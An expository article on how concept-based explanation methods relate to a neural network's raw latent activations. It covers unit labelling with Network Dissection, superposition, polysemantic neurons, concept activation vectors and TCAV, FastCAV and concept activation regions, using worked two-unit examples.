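# Concept activations and raw latent activations in explanations of neural networks

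## Latent activations, concept activations and what an explanation needs

A neural network uses layers of simple numerical operations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a class score or a next word. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its latent activations. These numbers determine the output, but most of them mean little to a person who reads them. Concept-based explanation methods convert the latent activations of one layer into another list of numbers, called concept activations. Each concept activation stands for something a person can recognise, such as stripes, a car wheel or a hostile film review, and the methods use these concepts to explain the output.

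The older alternative for images was a heatmap of important pixels. Such maps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there, as Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, recount an experiment that illustrates this difference. The experimenters printed captions on pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, then trained some models that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object. They asked fifty people to identify which kind of model they were looking at. With heatmaps, 52% were right, about what guessing would give, but with concept scores they were almost always right.

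That result compares concepts with pixels. It doesn't show whether a reader gains or loses when concept activations replace the network's latent activations. To answer that, we need to know how the two are related.

### Cutting the network at a layer

A network can be split at a chosen layer into two functions, g for everything up to the split and f for everything after it. An input x then gives a latent vector h = g(x) with d coordinates, called units, and the output is y = f(h). The split doesn't change what the network computes.

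In a convolutional image classifier, the units are channels. Each channel is the output of one small filter that slides across the image, so every position on a coarse grid has a vector with one number per channel. Near the output, many classifiers average these vectors over the grid, which leaves a single vector h for the whole image. The last step computes a weighted sum of h's coordinates for each class.

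A standard transformer language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything added by earlier layers' attention blocks (which move information between positions) and MLP blocks (which work on one position at a time). An analyst can take h from the residual stream or from inside an MLP block, where there are usually many more coordinates. Each coordinate there passes separately through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

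Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that multiplying all the word embeddings by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by its inverse, would change every coordinate but leave the model's behavior unchanged. They say that such representations, including the residual stream, have no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything. MLP neurons and convolutional channels are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual units. Even so, they often don't line up, and a single unit responds to several unrelated things (it is polysemantic).

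### Three things called a concept

Papers in this field use "concept" for at least three things. Barez and colleagues mean an idea, a "distinct, reusable unit of information" such as a dog or the colour red, and they allow for concepts that people have no word for. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that represents the latent activations of relevant inputs. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) at one point uses the word for the numerical coefficients that each example receives.

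"The stripes concept matters for zebras" could be a claim about animals, about how the zebra score responds when the latent activations h move in a certain direction, or about how much of this photograph's score came from stripes. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false. Here a *concept* is an idea, such as stripes. A *concept direction* d_k is a vector in latent space that someone takes to stand for the concept. A *concept activation* z_k is a number, computed from the h of one input, that measures how strongly the concept is present. The *concept projection* P is the rule that computes all K concept activations, z = P(h). It may be a few inner products or a small trained network.

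The directions form the rows of a dictionary D. The weighted sum ĥ = zD is the part of the latent vector h that the concepts reconstruct, and the residual h − ĥ is what remains.

(Work on language models mostly says "feature" where work on images says "concept", and the confusion carries over. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions of a feature and decline to commit to any of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, take a feature to be any function from a text to a number, which exists whether or not a model represents it.)

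A concept explanation normally gives the reader the concept activations for the input, an importance for each concept, and a picture or name to show what each concept means. Kumar and Ahuja write the explanation of one output as the pair of P(h) and a set of importances, which a visual interface then presents. The interface might show image patches on which the activation is high, or a name supplied by a person or another model. Readers rely almost entirely on this picture or name to understand the concept, but it isn't used to calculate the activations or importances, so an error in it doesn't change those numbers.

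### Two units, two concepts, one output

A layer with two units can show what the conversion does. For one input, the activations are h = (3, 1). The output is a single score with weights w = (2, −1), so y = 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Unit 1 contributes 6 to this score and unit 2 contributes −1.

We can also write h as a mixture of the concept directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1). Only d₂ has a nonzero second entry, so its coefficient must be 1. The first entries must add up to 3, which leaves 2 for d₁. Hence h = 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ and z = (2, 1), with no residual. Adding d₁ to h changes the score by w·d₁ = 2, and adding d₂ changes it by w·d₂ = 2 − 1 = 1. The contributions are therefore 2·2 = 4 and 1·1 = 1, which again add up to 5.

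Both accounts are exact, but unit 2 has a negative effect on the output and concept 2 has a positive one, even though z₂ equals the activation of unit 2 on every possible input. The −1 is the effect of raising unit 2 while unit 1 stays fixed. The +1 is the effect of a step along d₂, which raises both units together. Whether that activation of 1 raised or lowered the output is therefore undefined until we specify what stays fixed.

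Garg and colleagues distinguish a concept's *representation vector*, which the concept's presence adds to h, from its *probe vector*, which we multiply h by to read the concept. Here the representation vectors are d₁ and d₂, and the probe vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Read-out is perfect even though the representation vectors are not at right angles to each other, because each probe vector is at right angles to the other concept's representation vector.

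Many methods use one vector for both jobs and score a concept by the inner product of h with the concept's direction, as Yeh and colleagues do. With the same d₁ and d₂, the concept scores are 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 1. We can still recover the output from them, because w = 3·d₁ − 1·d₂ gives y = 3·3 − 1·4 = 5. In this sum, concept 2 again lowers the output, by 4.

| Account of y = 5 | Numbers read from h | Weight of each | Contributions |
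|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 1 | 2, −1 | 6, −1 |
| Concepts, with h written as a mixture of d₁ and d₂ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Concepts, with inner products of h and d₁, d₂ | 3, 4 | 3, −1 | 9, −4 |

Nothing is lost in any row, because two independent directions in two dimensions only re-describe h. Real explanations do lose information. If the reader sees only concept 1, then ĥ = (2, 0), the residual is (1, 1), and 1 of the 5 points goes unexplained. Information is also lost in a method that Yeh and colleagues describe, which approximates the output weights by a mixture of concept directions and allows only non-negative amounts, on the ground that negative ones are harder to interpret. Under that rule, the best fit to w is 2·d₁, which makes the explanation easier to read but predicts a score of 6, off by 1.

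### Faithful, correct, understandable

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Testing it requires a surrogate, a function s that turns the explanation into a predicted output ŷ. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if ŷ equals y on every input, and otherwise they measure the distance between the two across inputs. This test is weaker than the definition because it compares only outputs. All three rows of the table pass it on every input, yet they differ on what helped and what hurt.

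*Concept correctness* is how well a concept activation tracks the concept it is named after. Some papers call this faithfulness too, which is unfortunate because it concerns how the activation relates to the world, not how the network arrives at y. *Interpretability* is whether a person can understand the explanation, and only studies with people can settle that.

An explanation can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the score above is for "zebra" and the layer has a more realistic size of about two thousand units.

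- A printout of every unit's activation and output weight reproduces the score exactly. Nobody can take it in, and it names no concept, so it has no concept to be correct about. It is faithful and that is all.
- Suppose one unit tracks the amount of high-spatial-frequency energy in the photograph, flawlessly, but has an output weight of 0. An explanation that offers "high-spatial-frequency energy" as the reason for the score has measured its concept correctly. It is wrong about the model, and most readers would not know what it meant.
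- A panel shows the word "stripes" beside six zebra flanks. Everyone understands it. If the activation behind the panel really rises with fence posts, and someone drew the importance at random, then being understood is its only merit.

The middle case is a known hazard. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn that a probe (a classifier trained to read a concept from h) may pick up a correlation that the network never uses. Explanations like the panel also occur in practice. Kumar and Ahuja conclude from their benchmark that many visually compelling explanations are not faithful.

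### Why directions, and why more of them than units

All of this assumes that directions are a sensible place to look for concepts. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent concepts as directions in latent space. Elhage and colleagues split it into two properties. Decomposability means that h breaks down into parts that a person can understand independently. Linearity means that each part has a direction and that concepts present at the same time add up, as in z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. The concepts themselves can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input, since only the step from z to h has to be linear. Their main argument is that this is convenient for the network, because most of its computation consists of linear functions and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept that lies along a direction in a single step.

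Whether the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on which version one means. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three phenomena that "linear" can refer to: a linear probe can read the concept, a push along a direction can steer the output, and h is a sum of such directions. The hypothesis also has a strong version, on which all concepts are linear, and a weak one, on which some are. The strong version looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always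 reply that it doesn't cover the concept offered as a counterexample.

Lee, Canby and their co-authors therefore want people to state the claim for one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset, and to say whether it concerns what a probe can decode from h or what the model later uses. The choice of concept alone can determine whether a probe succeeds. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for "black" against "white" discs, but 99% for "mine" against "yours" on the same boards.

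*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. The two-unit example shows why this matters. Applying the matrix M that sends d₁ to (1, 0) and d₂ to (0, 1), and adjusting the output weights to compensate, gives an equivalent network with latent vector (2, 1) and weights (2, 1), whose *units* contribute 4 and 1. So when the basis is not privileged, there is no more reason to treat the explanation through units as the network's own than the explanation through concepts.

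If concepts are directions, a layer with d dimensions can hold at most d of them at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, and the network can tolerate this only while few features are active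 at once. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this result carries over to real networks.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many units are needed to represent m features when at most k are present at a time. About k² log m units are enough for linear probes to read every feature to within a fixed error, and linear probes can't manage with many fewer. A nonlinear decoder would need only about k log(m/k). For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units. These bounds show what is possible, but they don't establish whether training produces such representations.

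Superposition is the strongest reason to use concepts instead of units, since more than d concepts cannot each have their own unit in a layer of d units. But when K is larger than d, the latent vector no longer determines the concept activations, as it did in the worked example. If we add a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), to that example, h equals both 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ and 3·d₁ + 1·d₃. Both mixtures are exact and use two directions in positive amounts, but the first yields contributions of 4 and 1, and the second 6 and −1. The concept projection needs a further rule to choose between them, such as preferring the smallest total activation, which here favours the mixture with d₂. The dictionary is not uniquely determined either. Rocchi and colleagues note that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same latent activations equally well, and that the reconstruction error does not show which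 one is meaningful.

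## Explaining a network through its own units

The most direct way to explain an output is to leave h unchanged and find a meaning for each unit. An activation of 3.2 on one photograph means nothing by itself, so an analyst has to look at how the unit responds to many other inputs.

### Giving a unit a name

A common way to label a unit is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and pick out the ten or twenty that activate the unit most. If they are all photographs of lamps, the analyst calls the unit a lamp detector. For language models the inputs are passages of text, and another language model can write the label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses labels of this kind for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, a language model wrote twenty candidate descriptions, and the labellers kept the one that best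 helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. Activations in this model can be negative as well as positive, and each sign gets its own label. For example, one neuron has its highest activations on the English pronoun "it" and its lowest on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a measurement for convolutional networks. They assembled a set of images called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marking the exact pixels that the concept occupies. Their method then treats each unit as if it were trying to outline each concept:

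1. Record the unit's activation at every grid position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. For unit k and image x, call this region M_k(x).
3. Compare it with the region L_c(x) that Broden labels as concept c.

The overlap score is the intersection over union, added up over images, where |·| counts pixels:

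IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

A unit counts as a detector for concept c if its score for c is above 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

A threshold of 0.04 is lax for two regions of equal size, which need to share only about 8% of their area to reach it. It is harder to reach for large concepts, because the first step keeps the unit's region small and this limits the score. If the unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10%, the score is only 0.05 even when the unit's region lies entirely inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

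The vocabulary limits what the method can find. A unit that tracks a concept missing from Broden scores badly even if it tracks that concept precisely, and sometimes the method assigns a label that is only close, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that people had described as "horizontal lines". The score also depends only on the top 0.5% of positions. The photograph we want to explain may activate the unit at a middling level, where the score gives no evidence that the label still applies.

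Several later methods allow a wider range of labels. Lee and colleagues describe one that allows logical combinations, such as (water OR river) AND NOT blue. It gets higher overlap scores, partly because adding labels can never lower the best score. CLIP-Dissect uses a model that matches images with text to choose among 20,000 common English words, without needing outlined regions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number computed from the input as a unit that these procedures could label, including a weighted sum of neurons. They can therefore name concept activations as well as neurons and channels, with the same weaknesses.

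A label that fits a unit well doesn't show that the network relies on that unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Overall accuracy can miss a unit's importance, because a unit could be essential to one class in a thousand and barely affect accuracy across all of them. Still, only an intervention on the unit can show whether the network relies on it. Lee and colleagues mention an intervention that agreed with the label, in which removing the "tree" units from a network that generates pictures produced scenes with fewer trees.

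### The rotation experiment

In 2017 it was unclear whether individual units deserved special attention, because an earlier study had found them no more interpretable than random linear combinations of units. If that were right, a unit that detects lamps would be unremarkable, since almost any direction in latent space would detect something.

Bau and colleagues tested this on a version of the early image classifier AlexNet trained to recognise places. They multiplied the latent vector of its last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated coordinates detected 80% fewer concepts than the original units, and smaller rotations reduced the count by less.

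The rotation didn't remove any information, because later layers that begin by undoing Q compute exactly what they did before. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether later layers could learn to use rotated activations without being given the inverse. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on 365 types of scene, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original coordinates and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

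Two networks can perform equally well even if one has far more recognisable units. The experiment compared units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that units are the best directions available. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a well-chosen combination of channels represented a concept better than a single channel. How well units align with concepts also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which standardises each layer's activations, accuracy was slightly higher but far fewer concepts had detectors. They guess that batch normalisation makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training.

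### When the axes matter

Rotating h makes no difference if the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, but a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately gets in the way. Suppose two units have the values (5, −5) on their way into a ReLU, which turns them into (5, 0). If we first rotate the pair by about 53 degrees, it becomes (7, 1). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU leaves them alone, and rotating back gives (5, −5). The negative value that the ReLU should have removed is still there. We can reorder the units or rescale them by positive amounts without causing this trouble, but we can't mix them. (The rotated AlexNet avoided the problem because its later layers undid Q before doing anything else.)

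Elhage and colleagues use the term *privileged basis* for axes that the architecture singles out in this way, and they usually call only these axes "neurons".

The activations inside a transformer's MLP block have such a basis, but the block's outputs don't, because another matrix mixes the neurons before the block adds its result to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and they needed about a hundred times fewer MLP activations than MLP outputs. They think the outputs' lack of such a basis explains the difference.

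Engineers already rotate the residual stream for practical reasons. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a translation chip that works with eight-bit integers. A few channels of the model's residual stream held values so large that the chip couldn't represent the others accurately, and its output was nonsense. Its designers rotated the stream to spread the large values over all channels, and folded the rotation into every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The model still computed the same function, because the normalisation step divides by the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. The chip then reproduced the reference translation.

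The training algorithm probably causes the large values, since nothing in the architecture makes one residual channel different from another. Adam, a standard choice for transformers, keeps running statistics for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) identifies these statistics as the key factor behind the outlying activations. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the dependence in a small matrix-fitting problem, where rotating the starting point changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Plain gradient descent found the same matrix up to rounding error.

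We can't conclude that residual channels stand for concepts, because a channel can hold large values without representing anything recognisable. In the matrix problem, the random starting points favour no direction, so no set of axes can be best for Adam on average.

### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic even in a privileged basis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If an explanation cites this neuron, the reader can't tell from its activation which of these was present.

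Network Dissection tends to hide the problem because it gives each unit only its highest-scoring label. Zhou and colleagues do show one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and they describe both as having generalised a concept. That seems fair for horses and dogs, but there is no sharp line between a broad concept and a mixture of narrow ones.

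One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. The other is that the layer has enough units, but the concepts lie along directions other than the units' axes. These two cases need different remedies. Suppose a layer with two units represents one concept along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both units respond to both concepts, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own coordinate. If the layer also represents a third concept, two axes are too few to give each concept its own coordinate, and we need a dictionary with more directions than units.

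Bricken and colleagues found another source of polysemantic neurons that neither remedy addresses. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several things. They explain why with a toy case in which a single neuron, either on or off, has to help predict the next token. The input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token.

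- If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues believe this holds in general for the loss function language models use, though not for every loss function. In the toy case, the neuron encodes only "A or B", so no dictionary of any size could recover from it which of the two was present.

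### No residual

Raw units reconstruct h exactly, without any extra training, because the list of unit activations is h itself. Learned dictionaries usually reconstruct h only approximately, and Arora and colleagues cite the uninterpretable error terms this leaves as one reason for preferring neurons.

A list of a network's units covers the whole computation only if it is complete. A reader who sees twenty units out of two thousand is missing part of the computation, just as with a partial list of concepts. Arora and colleagues concede that even the neurons selected for one task are too many for a person to interpret easily.

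Labels are a second source of error. Suppose an explanation lists "horse: 4.1" for the unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and the photograph shows a dog. The label "horse" is wrong, even though 4.1 is exactly the activation the network computed.

### Explaining by similar examples

We can also use the whole latent vector without naming any of its coordinates. A nearest-example explanation compares h with the latent vectors of many known inputs and shows the inputs whose vectors are closest. For a photograph that the network classifies as a zebra, the reader might see the five training photographs with the most similar latent vectors. A prototype explanation compares h with a few vectors that stand for typical cases, such as the average latent vector of all zebra photographs. Both work in layers without a privileged basis, since rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between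 two vectors.

Neither shows how the examples are alike. The five photographs may be close to the new one because of the stripes, the dry grass or the animal's pose, and the reader has to guess which.

Closeness in latent space also doesn't guarantee a similar output. In the earlier two-unit example, h = (3, 1) and the output weights are (2, −1), which gives a score of 5. If the stored examples are A = (5, 1) and B = (4, 3), the explanation shows A, because A is at a distance of 2 from h and B is at about 2.24. But A has a score of 9, while B has a score of 5, the same as h. If we double the activation of unit 1 on every input and halve its output weight, all the scores stay the same, but A is now at a distance of 4 and B at about 2.83, so the explanation shows B. The example shown therefore depends on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the output.

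This objection is weaker against a classifier that computes its scores from distances to prototypes, because those distances are part of the model's computation. But the user still has to work out what the photograph and the prototype have in common.

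## Deriving concept activations from labelled examples

Explanations through units or similar examples require someone to work out afterwards what the numbers have in common. An analyst who starts with a concept can instead collect examples of it and find where they lie in latent space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used way to do this. The method represents a concept such as stripes by a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that separates the latent vectors of striped images from those of other images.

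### Making a CAV

The procedure needs a trained network, a chosen layer and two sets of images:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 images per concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the latent vector h of each image at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. Training produces a vector v and an offset b, and the classifier predicts "striped" when v·h + b is positive.
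4. Keep v, rescaled to length 1, as the CAV. It is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

Images of related concepts, such as dots and meshes, can also replace the random images. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV, which captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

The score z = v·h + b is a concept activation. It measures how far h lies on the striped side of the boundary. Kim and colleagues sorted images by a similar score, the cosine of the angle between h and v. When they sorted images of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. A CAV can therefore reflect other features that tend to appear with the concept in its examples.

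The same vector also gives a *sensitivity*, ∇f(h)·v, which is the rate at which the score f of one class changes as h moves along v. The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast f changes with each unit. Computing the sensitivity requires v but not the concept activation z. A photograph of a plain white horse has a low activation for stripes, but its zebra score can still be highly sensitive to them.

### From sensitivities to a TCAV score

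Sensitivity varies from image to image, so Kim and colleagues summarise it over a whole class. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images that have positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x in the class : ∇f(g(x))·v > 0}| / |{x in the class}|

If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities, so a concept that only slightly raises the zebra output for every photograph still scores 1. In the layer just before a linear output layer, f(h) is w·h plus a constant, so the sensitivity is w·v for every image and a single CAV can only score 0 or 1.

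Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, dots got a high score for zebras, but the test rejected those CAVs. Yeh and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random concepts, for which the "concept" images are also chosen at random.

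A concept can pass the test without being important. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The runs also share the same concept images, so the test doesn't measure whether another set of striped images would have given the same result.

Kim and colleagues used the captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers to check TCAV against something close to a known answer. They trained four networks on the pictures, with a different amount of error in the captions for each, then tested them on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the object. For cucumbers, the networks trained on less reliable captions did better without captions, and their TCAV scores for the object were higher. For cabs, accuracy and TCAV score were high throughout. This is good evidence for TCAV, but it covers only one contrast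 between two very different concepts.

A surprising TCAV score can also point to a mistake the network makes. In a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, a sign typical of level 2 had a relatively high score for level 1, and the network did often mistake level 1 for level 2.

### Detecting a concept and encoding it

A CAV comes from a classifier trained only to detect the concept, but sensitivity is computed using it as the direction in which h moves when the concept becomes stronger. Garg and colleagues distinguish these two directions as the probe vector and the representation vector, which can differ even when detection is perfect.

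Suppose two units have activations h = (c + n, n), where c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and n is noise that varies from image to image, as brightness might. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves exactly c, so the best detector is (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image changes only unit 1, so h changes by (1, 0).

Now let the class score be y = h₁ + 2h₂. Adding the concept raises y by 1, so the concept counts in favour of the class. The sensitivity along (1, −1), before we rescale v to length 1, is 1 − 2 = −1 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that the concept counts against the class, even though the concept activation is right on every image.

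A standard formula, Fisher's linear discriminant, shows where the two directions part. It sets

v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r)

where μ_c and μ_r are the mean latent vectors of the concept images and the random images, and Σ is the covariance of h within the two sets. In the example, the difference of means is (1, 0), the encoding direction. If c also varies a little, with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then Σ has rows (σ² + τ², σ²) and (σ², σ²). Multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives (1, −1)/τ². The factor Σ⁻¹ turns v away from the encoding direction in order to cancel the noise, and it does so however weak the noise is.

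*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) leaves this factor out for speed. It defines v as the mean latent vector of the concept images minus the mean latent vector of all the images, concept and random together. With sets of equal size, this is half the difference μ_c − μ_r, so in our example FastCAV returns (1, 0). The paper shows that FastCAV agrees with Fisher's discriminant if both sets follow Gaussian distributions whose spread is the same in every direction. The two-unit example violates this assumption because its units share noise.

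Speed matters because h usually includes every channel at every grid position, which gives 100,352 coordinates at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with support vector machines (SVMs), the linear classifiers usually used to compute CAVs, using 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time. Averaged over several layers of ResNet-50, computing a CAV took 1.1 seconds with FastCAV and 135 seconds with an SVM. FastCAV detected the concept with 89% accuracy, and the SVM with 87%. In the other networks where they could compare the two methods, the accuracies were also within three percentage points of each other.

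Ignoring Σ reduces accuracy only slightly, which is unsurprising given that 120 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for a hundred thousand coordinates. FastCAV was also more accurate than the full Fisher discriminant for various networks.

CAVs with similar accuracy can point in different directions. When Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images and changed the random ones, the SVM's CAVs for ResNet-50 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40, or an angle of about 66 degrees. For FastCAV the average was 0.82, partly because the mean of the concept images stays fixed and SVM training involves randomness. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a CAV in two and three dimensions and found that the classification loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles. Accuracy therefore constrains v only loosely, but a change in v can reverse the sign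 of the sensitivity.

The difference of means can capture patterns unrelated to the concept. If the striped images contain more grass than the random ones, part of v will point towards grass. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a method by Pahde and co-authors (2025) that reduces the influence of these distractor patterns.

### Concepts in several clusters

A CAV also relies on the assumption that one flat boundary can separate the latent vectors of images with the concept from those of images without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that training does not push a network to arrange its latent vectors this way. A classifier of tigers, zebras, lions and cows has to make each class easy to separate, but its training labels don't include "striped".

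Suppose the layer has two units, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but not the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The means of the striped and the plain animals are both (0, 0), so FastCAV can't return a direction. The layer still encodes stripes, because every striped animal is at either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

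Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore describe a concept by a region of latent space. They use a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is large when two latent vectors are close together, and define the concept density at h as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, h′) over concept examples − average of κ(h, h′) over counterexamples

With κ = exp(−distance²/2), the density ρ(h) in our example is about 0.37 at the tigers and zebras and −0.37 at the lions and cows. We can treat ρ(h) as a concept activation, but the concept has no direction, so it can't supply a row of the dictionary D, and we can't use it to reconstruct h as a weighted sum. In practice, a kernel SVM marks out the region, and it needs only some of the examples to classify a new h.

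If the kernel depends only on distance, changes to latent space that preserve distances, such as rotations, don't affect the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this and present it as an advantage, because two layers with the same geometry get the same explanation. A linear SVM has the same property, since rotating h and v together changes neither v·h nor the length of v. The guarantee doesn't cover rescaling the units, a weakness that nearest-example explanations share.

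"Concept Activation Regions" tested its regions on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 examples and 200 counterexamples per concept. The kernel classifiers that define the regions were substantially more accurate on new examples than linear classifiers, especially in the later layers. The paper also replaced the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Across pairs of class and concept, TCAR's correlations with the share of examples that people had marked as showing the concept were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

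This comparison favours TCAR by design. A TCAR score is how often a concept classifier detects the concept in a class, so an accurate classifier's scores are bound to match the human labels. The score doesn't use f or its gradient. If a network encoded wing colour but didn't use it to classify birds, the TCAR score for black wings in crows would still be high. TCAR therefore measures concept correctness, while TCAV is meant to measure how the concept affects the output.

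The same caution applies to their medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. They trained classifiers that could read each patient's tumour grade from the network's latent activations with 90–100% accuracy, and concluded that the network had discovered the grading system. But the network's inputs included the two scores that doctors use to compute the grade, so the classifiers' accuracy may show only that the network kept this information. The classifiers were also linear in this case, so CAVs would have worked as well.

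### Other layers, other concepts, other positions

The CAV for a concept can be easy to find in one layer and hard to find in another. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how accurately a ResNet-50 came to represent them during training, "wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last block.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined whether CAVs from different layers mean the same thing. They call two CAVs consistent if adding v₁ in an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in a later one. They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats with period v₁. Real layers are very unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet-50, they searched directly for the v₂ that best matched a given v₁, but a discrepancy remained.

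Because the definition is so strict, disagreements between TCAV scores are more informative. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain shapes of various colours and textures, to control which concepts determine each class. In one network, the "cross" concept had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs detected crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer. They then scored the consistency of each pair of concept and class, from 1 if the influence has the same direction in all layers to 0 if the layers are evenly split. The score was 0.5 or less for 23% of pairs in Elements and for 14% of pairs in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. They recommend computing CAVs for several layers, which reveals such conflicts but doesn't show which layer's result to trust.

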